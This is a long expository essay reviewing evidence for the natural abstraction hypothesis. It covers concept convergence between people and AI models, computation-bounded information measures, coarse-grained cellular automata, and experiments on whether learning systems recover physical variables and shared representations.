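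The typicality results concern differences within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues checked whether the embedding for "robin" was also closer to the one for "bird", and found only a weak relation between typicality and closeness. The layers that separated categories best generally matched human typicality judgments less well than the models' input layers did.

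Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by adding the number of bits a category reveals about an item to the average squared distance between embeddings and the centre of their category. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always score lower than the human categories. This is limited evidence for their conclusion, because the clustering algorithm works by reducing exactly those distances, which gives its clusters an advantage over categories that people formed without seeing any embeddings.

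The weak typicality scores don't show that a model lacks information about typicality. The model could encode it in a form that distances between embeddings don't capture, and still rank birds as people do when asked. The study required access to embeddings, so it excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and the strongest current models are newer than those.

The more important limitation for the natural abstraction hypothesis is that the models learned from human writing, which already groups robins with sparrows and chairs with tables. Word2Vec and GloVe recover much of this structure from simple patterns in text. The study is therefore good evidence that quite different learning systems can pick up human categories from human writing, but it doesn't show that they would find the same categories without it.

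### Justice, love and humour

Values are a harder case than cars, because the relevant facts may be mostly in human minds. An early commenter on Wentworth's hypothesis argued that a human concept can be a natural abstraction only if it depends mainly on the thing it describes, and not on our evolutionary history, culture or biology. "Tree" seems more likely to meet this condition than "justice". Part of our idea of justice may come from general facts about cooperation, since any group whose members deal with each other repeatedly has reasons to punish cheats. But it probably also depends on human social instincts, which reflect a long series of evolutionary accidents.

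A comment on Wentworth's 2025 plan similarly objects that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural concepts for humans but less so for an AI with a different kind of mind. The commenter adds that we care about more than our current concepts. People change their values as they learn and reflect, and the direction of change may also depend on how human minds work. An AI would then need a concept of what people would want after much more thought, and the commenter doubts that it would form that concept without being taught.

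Wentworth accepts that needs affect which abstractions a mind uses. People who have always lived on a tropical island have no use for "snow", and an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of trees. But he expects a mind's needs, like limits on its generality, to affect only which concepts it uses from one roughly discrete set, with no continuous range of slightly different tree concepts. If so, researchers could identify a human concept in an AI without first having a complete theory of human values.

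He compares this to finding clusters in a scatter of points. One method might find six clusters, another might merge them into three, and a third into two. The methods may also disagree slightly about where each cluster ends, but they won't produce a smooth range of alternatives between six clusters and one. The furniture example fits this picture reasonably well, because English and Chinese each use a division that is plainly there. Someone who could remember only one bit about each seat would choose between the two divisions according to whether space or comfort mattered more.

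It is much less clear that justice comes in clusters. The discreteness claim is still unproven, and clusters in data about trees would not imply clusters in data about fairness. One commenter compared forming concepts to lossy compression of a picture, where a slight change in what the viewer cares about slightly changes the best compressed picture. Wentworth replied that such small differences are compatible with his view. These differences could still matter for values, because a powerful AI that pursued a slightly wrong idea of fairness might do a great deal of harm.

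A change in American property law can be used to test the two positions. The law traditionally held that a landowner owned the space above the land, to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, this would have let any landowner forbid flights overhead, so the law changed. The commenter who raised the example concluded that people adjust concepts to serve their purposes. Wentworth thought that the concept of ownership had stayed the same and that lawyers had merely defined it badly. His explanation is plausible for a word such as "wood", where a microscope can reveal more about something people already recognise. It is less plausible for ownership, because the way people used land before aeroplanes need not have determined whether others could fly over it.

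### What could evidence settle?

An AI can have an accurate model of human values even if physics doesn't favour those values over others. People's judgments are facts about the world, and an AI that has to deal with people has good reason to predict them. Similarly, an anthropologist can learn which jokes a village finds funny without sharing its sense of humour. Researchers can test an AI's model of human values by asking it to predict people's judgments about new cases.

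Having such a model is also different from acting on it. Another commenter on Wentworth's 2025 plan distinguishes between whether an AI contains human value concepts and whether people can point the AI at them. A mind built like ours would be more likely to contain the concepts, but that wouldn't make it easier for people to point the mind at them.

Wentworth hopes to point an AI at a goal by redirecting its search process. A commenter in the same discussion objects with a thought experiment about a person who will spend 50 years alone on an island with plenty of food. Someone makes a small change to the person's brain at the start, hoping to make them spend much of that time on one problem in number theory. The commenter argues that the person would soon wonder why they were doing it, and that the curiosity they needed to solve the problem would keep leading them to other questions. A second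 commenter points out that people can easily make plans for goals they don't have by imagining that they have them. This shows that people can separate planning from goals for a few minutes. Experiments on AI systems are needed to find out whether the separation could hold for years, or in a very different mind.

Alex Altair's idea of comparing agents with slightly different goals could also help test whether concepts are discrete. To find out how much "justice" depends on human instincts, researchers would need systems that had never learned from human writing or behaviour. Simulated agents that trade, share and cheat might develop something like fairness, since repeated dealings can reward it. It is harder to imagine an environment without people that would give them our sense of humour.

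Comparing the concepts that independently trained AI systems learn could not settle which concept of justice an AI ought to follow. If a thousand such systems all arrived at the same concept and it differed from ours, we would have learned something important about minds and their environments, but we would still have to decide whether to accept that concept.

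## Does the best summary depend on computing power?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems measure information in bits, and they count a bit the same whether an observer can use it immediately or only after a trillion years of calculation.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a *one-way permutation*, a rule f that maps each string of bits x to a unique string f(x) of the same length. A computer can calculate f(x) from x quickly, but finding x from f(x) would take impractically long. If X is a random string of 1,000 bits, X and f(X) share all 1,000 bits of information because each determines the other. Yet an observer who has only f(X) has almost no chance of finding X.

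Limits on computing power can favour one of two mathematically equivalent natural latents. Suppose one part of a system contains X and another contains f(X). Both are then exact natural latents over the two parts, and under the theorems they are two labels for the same thing. But an observer with limited computing power can use only f(X), because it is easy to calculate from the first part and can be read directly from the second, while X can't feasibly be recovered from the second part.

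A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. The one in JAX, a software library for machine learning, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a billion bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could test every seed against the first few hundred bits, find the one that matches and predict the rest. For this observer, the seed is a perfect summary of the string. To an observer who can't carry out the search, the output of a good generator looks like a billion coin tosses, which have no short summary.

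Modern cryptography relies on one-way functions and pseudorandom generators, although nobody has proved that either exists.

### Information an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal observer with one who can use only a limited set V of predictors. Each predictor takes some evidence x, or no evidence, and gives probabilities for the outcome y. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average value of −log₂ f[x](y) that any predictor f in V achieves, and H_V(Y) is the lowest value without evidence. The usable information is the difference:

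I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary mutual information.

For example, let X be two coin tosses and let Y record whether they match. X determines Y, so they share one bit. But if the observer's predictors can look at only one coin, they can't predict Y better than chance, and the usable information is zero. If someone replaces the first coin with a note stating whether the coins match, the same predictors can read the note, and the usable information rises to one bit.

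Computation can never increase ordinary mutual information, because an ideal observer could already have worked out the result. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. The encrypted message and the plain text carry the same mutual information about any topic, but decryption makes the topic much easier to predict. Usable information also depends on direction. For a one-way permutation f, it is high from X to f(X) and very low from f(X) to X.

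The proof of the telephone theorem requires that no shell contain information about the source that earlier shells lacked. But usable information can increase from one shell to the next. When a receiver decrypts a satellite broadcast, a viewer learns more from the screen than from the radio waves outside the house. So an observer with limited computing power who finds nothing useful in one shell can't conclude that shells further out will be useless too.

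The same distinction matters to researchers looking for human concepts inside an AI. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about something in a form that simple predictors can't use.

### Structure and noise

Usable information measures how well an observer can predict, but not how much the observer has to learn to do so. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of the second quantity. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T. The best program is the one with the smallest value of

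length of P in bits + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The first term, for the best program, is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure an observer with that time limit can find. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the amount that still looks random to that observer. A repeating pattern scores low on both. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the output's length.

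Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's average prediction error, its loss, falls as it learns. The simpler of two methods adds up how far the loss was above its final value at each point in training. If the loss fell steadily from 2 bits per symbol to 1 over a million symbols, the estimate would be 500,000 bits. The more rigorous method trains a second network on data that the first one generates, and adds up the differences between their predictions. Its estimates are typically several times lower, but they correlate well with those of the simpler method.

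Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black or white cells that all change together at every step. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule sets the middle cell's next colour for each colouring, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

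- *Rule 15* gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's colour, so after 48 steps the original pattern has just moved 48 places. The networks soon learned this, and both measures were low.
- *Rule 30* produced rows that looked completely random to the networks. Time-bounded entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was close to zero, although applying the rule 48 times would have given every answer exactly.
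- *Rule 54* produced a mixture. The networks kept improving as they received more computing power, and epiplexity was high.

In another experiment, the networks predicted rule 54 over 64 steps. Some had to give the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With limited computing power the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning about gliders, small patterns that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. These networks had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it step by step.

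The evidence about what the networks learned is indirect, because it comes from their losses and estimated program lengths. But the result suggests that "glider" is a useful concept for an observer who lacks the computing power to run the rule, but unnecessary otherwise. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual. With natural data, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure.

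### Simple rules for complicated automata

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that many complicated systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can predict them much faster than by running them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether such systems might still have predictable summaries. They tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules as follows:

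1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Give every possible block a label, using fewer labels than there are blocks.
3. Run the original rule for N steps from every possible set of three neighbouring blocks.
4. Check whether the three old labels always determine the middle block's new label. If so, the labels follow a cellular automaton of their own. If not, try other labels or another block size.

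The match has to be exact for every starting row. An observer who cares only about the labels can then forget the cells and run the coarse rule.

The method worked for 240 of the 256 rules, including some of the most complicated. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. The search takes a lot of computing because, even with only two labels, there are 65,534 ways to label blocks of four cells without giving every block the same label, and over four billion ways for blocks of five. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that the 16 failures reflect limited computing power. They argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale.

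Some of the summaries resemble everyday concepts. Rule 184 is a crude model of single-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Labelling each pair of cells by the number of cars it contains gives a coarse rule with three labels (zero, one and two), in which a run of twos represents a traffic jam.

Rule 146 looks random, and may be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and labelled a block black only if all three cells were black. These labels follow rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. This happens because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, so large black patches shrink at a steady rate, whatever happens around them.

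This summary is exact but soon becomes uninformative. In a random starting row, one block in eight is completely black. That fraction falls to one in 512 after three steps and one in 32,768 after six. By then the coarse row is white almost everywhere, while the cells keep changing in a complicated way.

Rule 110 is a harder test because it can simulate any computer and so is certainly irreducible. One of its coarse versions relies on the rule never producing the five-cell pattern white, black, white, black, white. This version gives that pattern one label and every other block another, so the first label disappears after one coarse step and the prediction is trivial. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found versions that discard only details with no lasting effect. These keep far more of the behaviour but simplify it much less. With blocks of 12 cells, these versions eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096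 possible blocks, or 28 percent.

An irreducible system can therefore have a simple summary, but that summary may not help predict anything an observer wants to know. In rule 146, replacing one block of cells with another that has the same label can change cells across an ever wider region without ever changing the labels. Whether the replaced detail matters depends on what the observer wants to predict, so Israeli and Goldenfeld call "redundant" a "subjective qualifier" in such cases.

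### Are such patterns real?

In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose a picture of 900 pixels shows black and white stripes, but a random tenth of the pixels are the wrong colour. Listing every pixel takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes might take 30 bits and listing the errors about 420, so the stripes are a real pattern despite the noise.

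Dennett adds that two observers could both make money by betting on predictions from different patterns in the same data. One might use a simple pattern that is often wrong, and the other a more elaborate pattern that is wrong less often. In his view, there need be no further fact that makes one observer right and the other wrong.

By his standard, the output of a pseudorandom generator contains a real pattern, because the seed and the program together are much shorter than the output. But no observer without the seed could use this pattern. A pattern can therefore be real without being a natural abstraction, which also has to be useful to a wide range of minds.

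*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", a better term than "subjective" for most of these results. Finzi and colleagues' definition requires someone to choose the time limit, but the data then determine how much structure there is to find. Similarly, the available pistons determined how much work a chemist could extract from Jaynes's argon.

### Limits that all observers share

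If the best summary depends on an observer's resources, minds with different resources might have very different concepts. In the pixel game from *Abstractions are not Natural*, for example, an agent with enough memory could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels and would not need the concept of a top half. It would have a reason to form that concept only if it were under pressure to keep its program short.

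The natural reply is that every physically possible mind has limited computing power, and that this shared limit matters more than the differences between minds. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about natural data. A short program that simulated the basic laws of physics might in principle account for all of it, but they think running the program would probably take more computation than any physically possible observer could perform.

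A rough calculation for a gas supports this reply. Each molecule of air collides about five billion times a second, so a mole of air has about 1.5 × 10³³ collisions a second. A computer that could process a billion billion collisions a second would need about 48 million years to simulate one second of the gas. Neither a human nor an AI a billion times faster than a human could come close to simulating every collision.

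In the gas, though, computing power isn't even the main obstacle, because an infinitely fast computer would still lack precise enough data.

Finzi and colleagues showed something similar with the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection. They trained a language model to predict the system's state after 30 Lyapunov times, during which a small error grows by a factor of about ten trillion. Giving the model the starting state, rounded to 10 bits, did not improve its predictions, but the model did learn how often the system visits each region. If a real system were measured this coarsely, a faster computer would not recover its path, because the measurement would lack the digits that determine it.

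With a cipher the situation is reversed, because the observer has all the data and lacks only the computing power to use them. Suppose two observers try to find a pseudorandom generator's seed by testing every possibility, one at a million seeds a second and the other at a million billion.

| Length of seed | Slower observer | Faster observer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 13 days | 1 millisecond |
| 60 bits | 37,000 years | 19 minutes |
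| 128 bits | 10²⁵ years | 10¹⁶ years |

Neither observer can find a 128-bit seed, so the difference in their computing power doesn't matter. If the seed has only 60 bits, the faster observer soon has a complete summary of the string, while the slower one sees only noise. The kind of computer can matter as well as its speed, since Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break RSA. Knowledge matters even more, because anyone who has the seed can reproduce the string on an ordinary laptop.

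Finzi and colleagues found the same steep rise in computation when they trained networks to predict the result of running rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The networks eventually did as well as possible without seeing the hidden cells, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of cells hidden.

The reply therefore works when the missing data or the required computation is out of reach for everyone, but it fails for problems that some feasible minds can solve and others can't. Such problems occur in nature as well as in cryptography. The sequence of amino acids in a protein largely determines its folded shape, but for decades biologists usually had to find the shape by experiment. Programs such as AlphaFold can now predict many shapes from the sequence. An observer who needed to know both the sequence and the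 shape, but had no such program, would have to record them as two separate facts.

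## Do learning systems recover the same physical variables?

Researchers can test convergence directly by training several learning systems on the same physical system and checking whether they arrive at the same variables. A fair test has to start from raw data, such as spins or pixels, because a learner that receives temperature as an input hasn't discovered it. The training labels mustn't reveal the variables either. The learners should differ in more than their random starting points, since near-copies of one design may agree whatever the world is like. Researchers also have to compare the learners' variables as well as their predictions, because two learners can predict equally well from different variables. No experiment described here meets all of these conditions.

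### Order parameters from raw spins

The earliest tests used the Ising model. In *Discovering Phase Transitions with Unsupervised Learning*, Wang (2016) simulated the model at 14 temperatures and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to 1,400 spin patterns, without supplying the temperatures or specifying which sites were neighbours. PCA finds the weighted sum of spins that varies most across the patterns. On a 40 × 40 grid, every spin had the same weight, so the sum was proportional to the magnetization.

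*Discovering Phases, Phase Transitions and Crossovers through Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) calls this unsurprising, because the order parameter is so evident. It is also expected mathematically, because PCA always selects waves, apart from sampling noise, on a grid that wraps around and whose sites are all alike. A uniform sum is the longest wave, so the algorithm only had to identify which wave was strongest. *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model* (2024) adds that taking equal numbers of patterns from each temperature is essential for identifying the correct order parameter, and the researcher makes that choice.

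In a harder second test, Wang required exactly half the spins to point up, so the magnetization was always zero. At low temperatures the grid splits into one mostly-up region and one mostly-down region. PCA found four important sums, whose weights formed waves that fit once across the grid in either direction. Adding the squares of the four sums gave a number that is large when the two regions exist and small when they melt. Wang hadn't known beforehand which quantity would reveal the transition.

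PCA would also work on the Mattis magnet. Given many patterns from one such magnet, it would assign negative weights to the sites where up and down are reversed. The weights would therefore show which sites are reversed, information that an observer of a single pattern lacks.

In *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions*, Wetzel (2017) came closer to a fair test by comparing several kinds of learner, from PCA to neural networks called variational autoencoders. He used the Ising model and a three-dimensional magnet whose spins can point in any direction within a plane. In both, the learned variables corresponded to the known order parameters. But an algorithm can detect a transition without finding the standard order parameter. In *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters* (2017), PCA gave signs of a transition in a model from particle physics, but its components did not correlate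 with that parameter.

Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, trained a neural network on patterns labelled as coming from above or below the critical temperature. It classified new patterns from a 40 × 40 grid with up to 99 percent accuracy. When they trained a smaller network with three hidden units, the input to each unit became almost a linear function of the magnetization. A network trained on square grids also located the transition on a triangular grid at a temperature of 3.636 in units of the interaction strength, close to the exact value of 3.641.

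The network's training labels specified the two phases and the boundary between them, so this is weaker evidence of discovery than Wang's. A network trained on labels can also learn a shortcut. In a model with topological order, a network perfectly separated patterns at zero temperature from random ones. Carrasquilla and Melko altered the test patterns and found that the network relied only on a rule that the spins around each small square obey, and not on the large closed loops that make the phase topological.

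### Counting the variables in a video

Spins are already the right microscopic variables for a magnet, whereas *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) started from video. The researchers filmed a double pendulum, a lava lamp, a fire and other moving systems, and simulated several more. They trained a neural network to compress each pair of frames into a short code and predict the next frames from it, then estimated how many independent numbers the code contained.

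One way to estimate this is to count how many codes lie near a given code. If the codes vary in four independent directions, doubling the search distance multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2⁴ = 16. A double pendulum needs four variables, such as the angles and angular velocities of its two arms. According to Columbia Engineering, the program estimated 4.7, which the team considered close enough. Two of the four variables it then produced roughly matched the arms' angles, but the researchers couldn't identify the other two. When the program was restarted, it produced the same number of variables, but the variables were different. Nobody knows the correct number for the fire or the lava lamp, so the researchers couldn't check those estimates.

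A network can find the right number of variables for a single pendulum without finding the familiar ones. The pendulum's state can be given as an angle and a velocity, or as an energy and a position within the swing. Each pair can be calculated from the other, and any smooth, reversible change of variables leaves the count at two. The count therefore supports the fixed-summary reading of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which the dynamics determine what an observer has to keep track of. It doesn't support the fixed-variables reading, because nothing in the pendulum's motion required the network to use angles. It also gives little reason to expect that people will recognise human concepts inside an AI.

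Later work tries to narrow the choice. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) looks for variables that change smoothly over time, and *LyTimeT* (2025) replaces backgrounds and hides parts of the picture so that the network must use the motion. These preferences are sensible, but researchers supply them. *Physics from Video* (2026) still treats the learned variable as the true state up to an unknown change of coordinates.

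Networks without such a narrow code may not form compact variables. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that several video models spread information about motion over many dimensions. It contrasts them with a network trained on physics simulations, in which changing a few directions of internal activity could control recognisable physical phenomena. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that the behaviour of models trained to predict pixels also varies in how well it reproduces physical laws.

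### Kepler or Newton?

Planetary orbits are a cleaner test because the right answer has been known for centuries. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained these ellipses with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun and r is the distance between them.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer (109 million parameters), the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it a little further (fine-tuning) to predict forces. If it had already been using Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples.

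When Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that matched the transformer's predicted forces in five samples of solar systems, they got five different and physically meaningless ones. Three of the five didn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. In a broader test, they fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended on the planets' true state. It often treated similar states differently, and it often failed to distinguish states that weren't similar.

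Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. After training on millions of games, their models chose legal moves about 90 percent of the time. But when a model had to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong while getting the set of legal next moves exactly right. It had grouped boards by their legal next moves. This grouping is coarser than Shalizi and Moore's causal states, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different futures.

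A transformer can work this way because it can reread the whole game before every move, so it is under little pressure to carry a compact summary forward. Recurrent networks, which pass everything through a memory of fixed size, did better on a simpler test in which an agent moved along a line of five positions. When two sequences of moves ended at the same position, one recurrent network scored 0.78 out of 1 for treating them alike, and the transformer scored 0.48. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that a narrow channel favours the smallest mediator. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tries to create the same pressure in a transformer by also training it to predict its own next internal state from the current one.

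Two replies to Vafa and colleagues appeared in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed how the model learned. The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the model could see. They then tested how well a simple weighted sum of the model's internal activity could reproduce various physical quantities (1 is a perfect fit):

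| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A formula shows why a short memory leads to forces. Over a small time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

A model given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, and hence the force, whereas a model given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it. Fitting the ellipse also gave more accurate long-range predictions, because it averages out noise.

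Liu and colleagues call the first model a physicist and the second a curve-fitter, but the second is at least as interesting for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The size, shape and orientation of an undisturbed orbit are conserved, while the force changes with the planet's distance from the Sun. Any stretch of the orbit determines the same ellipse, so the ellipse is close to a natural latent over separate stretches of one orbit. Different orbits have Newton's law in common. The two models had almost the same information available. In a plane, a position and a velocity take four numbers to specify, as do an ellipse and the planet's place on it, and each set determines the other if the direction of travel is known.

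Newton's variables are useful in more situations than Kepler's. A second massive planet would pull the first away from its ellipse, but Newton's law would still apply. Vafa and colleagues left out the forces between planets, so a learner that used Kepler's variables would do no worse on their training data.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blamed the test instead. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and fitted only a weighted sum of its internal activity to the forces. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a weighted sum of the raw inputs. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and training on them had erased information about speed and distance.

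Fine-tuning can also make a model appear to have already learned a variable when it hadn't. None of the networks predicted the gas in a simulated supernova well, and estimates of the gas's internal energy from a weighted sum of the best network's activity were off by 140 percent on average. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 percent by teaching the network something it hadn't learned before.

Both groups may be right about the orbits. As Vafa and colleagues had pointed out, a model doesn't necessarily use every quantity that can be read from it. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered was also only approximate, with an extra term alongside 1/r². To fit a weighted sum to the force, a researcher must already know to look for force. The transformer probably contained much of what Newton's law requires, but in a form that it didn't apply to new problems.

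That month Stakenborg also surveyed attempts to make machines rediscover physical laws. She concluded that prediction alone isn't enough to find them, and that the successes depend on researchers building the right physics into the learner. For example, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the inverse-square law from 30 years of real data on the solar system, but their network had Newton's second and third laws built in. She thinks the result of Vafa and colleagues directly refutes the idea that pressure to predict leads to the true laws.

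"Refutation" is too strong a word, given what Internò and colleagues found in the same kind of model. The assumptions Liu and colleagues added, such as smooth space and a short memory, are also much more general than Newton's laws. A commenter on Stakenborg's survey compared such assumptions to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that human scientists also have to learn. Still, Liu and colleagues chose a memory of exactly two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations. A learner without that knowledge would have had good reason to choose the longer memory, because it predicted better.

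### Models of molecules and materials

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models that differed much more than the orbit transformers did. Some took molecules as strings of letters, some took the 3D positions of atoms, and others were protein models or general language models. The researchers gave the models the same structures and compared their representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each input. By their main measure, two representations are aligned if they place the same structures near one another.

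Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately had representations more like that of the best model. Models that used strings were also noticeably aligned with some that used atomic positions, although a string leaves out the molecule's three-dimensional shape. Alignment between sequence-based and structure-based protein models was almost twice as high as between the best-aligned pairs of string-based and position-based models for small molecules. The representations had a similar number of independent directions across designs, about 5 for small molecules and 10 for a varied set of materials.

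This is some of the best evidence for convergence, because most of these models rely little on photographs or everyday words. But the materials models weren't independent. They learned to predict energies calculated with the same standard approximation to quantum mechanics, often taken from the same database. On familiar materials, two models with different designs and the same training data were more alike than two with the same design and different data.

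The MACE-OFF family of models predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations were unlike those of other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. A competing model did much better on a more varied test.

Agreement didn't guarantee accuracy either. On large molecules unlike those in their training data, almost all the models performed badly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information and missed the same things. In these cases, models with similar designs resembled each other most. A high alignment score alone therefore doesn't show that models have learned the information they need.

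### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Edamadaka and colleagues extended an idea from research on images and text. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of a more fundamental reality. In the hypothesis, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are two such shadows.

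Their main evidence came from comparing each item's neighbours, the other items that a model places closest to it. Suppose researchers have 1,000 photographs with captions. For each photograph, they list the ten others that a vision model places closest to it, and the ten photographs whose captions a language model places closest to its caption. Two random lists would share about 0.1 items on average. Larger and more capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

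Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether this growth was real. Larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, and comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting only the best match raises the scores further. One can measure the effect of chance by shuffling the items so that photographs no longer match their captions, then recalculating the scores. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction but the growth in shared neighbours remained, meaning that the models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were.

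Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove the growth in overall similarity. They regard whether the overall structure converges as an open question.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify this. If any linear translation between models counts, agreement can become trivial. For example, if each model describes an item with 2,000 numbers and researchers compare only 1,000 items, some linear formula will almost always translate one model's descriptions perfectly into the other's, even if the models have nothing in common. Requiring equal distances between items is too strict, since models of different sizes and designs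 will rarely satisfy it.

Comparing natural latents requires another standard, because relabelling a latent can stretch distances and change which items are neighbours. Two models can therefore give different distances between items without contradicting Wentworth and Lorell's theorems. They could also give the same neighbours for 1,000 photographs without sharing an identifiable variable. A direct test would have to check whether one model's variable can be calculated from the other's on new examples.

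### Shared data or a shared world?

Stakenborg accepts that models are converging but attributes this to human categories in their training data and to neural networks' shared tendency to find simple, smooth solutions. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras designed for the wavelengths people see. Language models learn from what people thought worth writing down. She thinks other stable sets of concepts probably exist, which a learner trained on very different data might reach.

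Defenders of convergence can reply that this is to be expected from narrow training data, and that adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would push models towards a single account of the world. Stakenborg answers that people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them. This is true but not enough for her argument, since shared data can still convey the world's structure to the models. People photograph dogs partly because dogs exist. The question is how much the models would still agree if the data, instruments and designs were different.

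The evidence is mixed. The shared-data explanation is strongest for language models, which can pick up human categories from the patterns in human writing. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether the factors that should make models converge also make them more like human brains, but such comparisons don't help much here because human brains produced the text that the models learned from. Shared data also accounts well for the materials models, which resembled each other most when they had the same training data.

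Human influence on the data is a less convincing explanation of why models agree about magnets and proteins. Human culture doesn't affect the spins in a simulated magnet, although a researcher chose to record them. Protein sequences come from evolution, and models that use them still agree considerably with models that use protein structures. However, protein scientists built both the sequence and structure databases, and some of the models had learned from both.

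Learning systems can also recover different variables from the same data. Liu and colleagues' model learned either ellipses or forces from the same orbits, depending on how much memory they gave it. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network found the dimer model's electric field only when it had to keep information about distant regions.

### An experiment with known natural latents

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train learners with different sensors and goals on one simulated system whose natural latents the researchers already know. A metal disc made of particles and spinning freely on an axle would work. At any moment, widely separated patches of the disc share its angle, rotation speed and temperature, and very little else. A patch of a million particles determines the temperature to within about 0.1 percent.

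Each learner would observe a different patch. One might receive the positions of particles, another the vibrations of a probe touching the metal, and a third the light the patch gives off. Every sensor would have to provide enough information to recover all three quantities, since otherwise a failure to agree would only mean that one learner lacked the necessary data. The networks should have different designs and learn from separate runs of the simulation, with no human text or labels.

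The learners should also have different goals. One might have to predict the motion of a distant patch, another to stop the disc at a chosen angle, and another to keep a nearby object cool. As in the pixel game, a learner with one narrow goal might track only what that goal requires. Some learners should therefore find out their goal only late in each run, which would test Wentworth's claim that general-purpose minds converge even when narrow ones don't.

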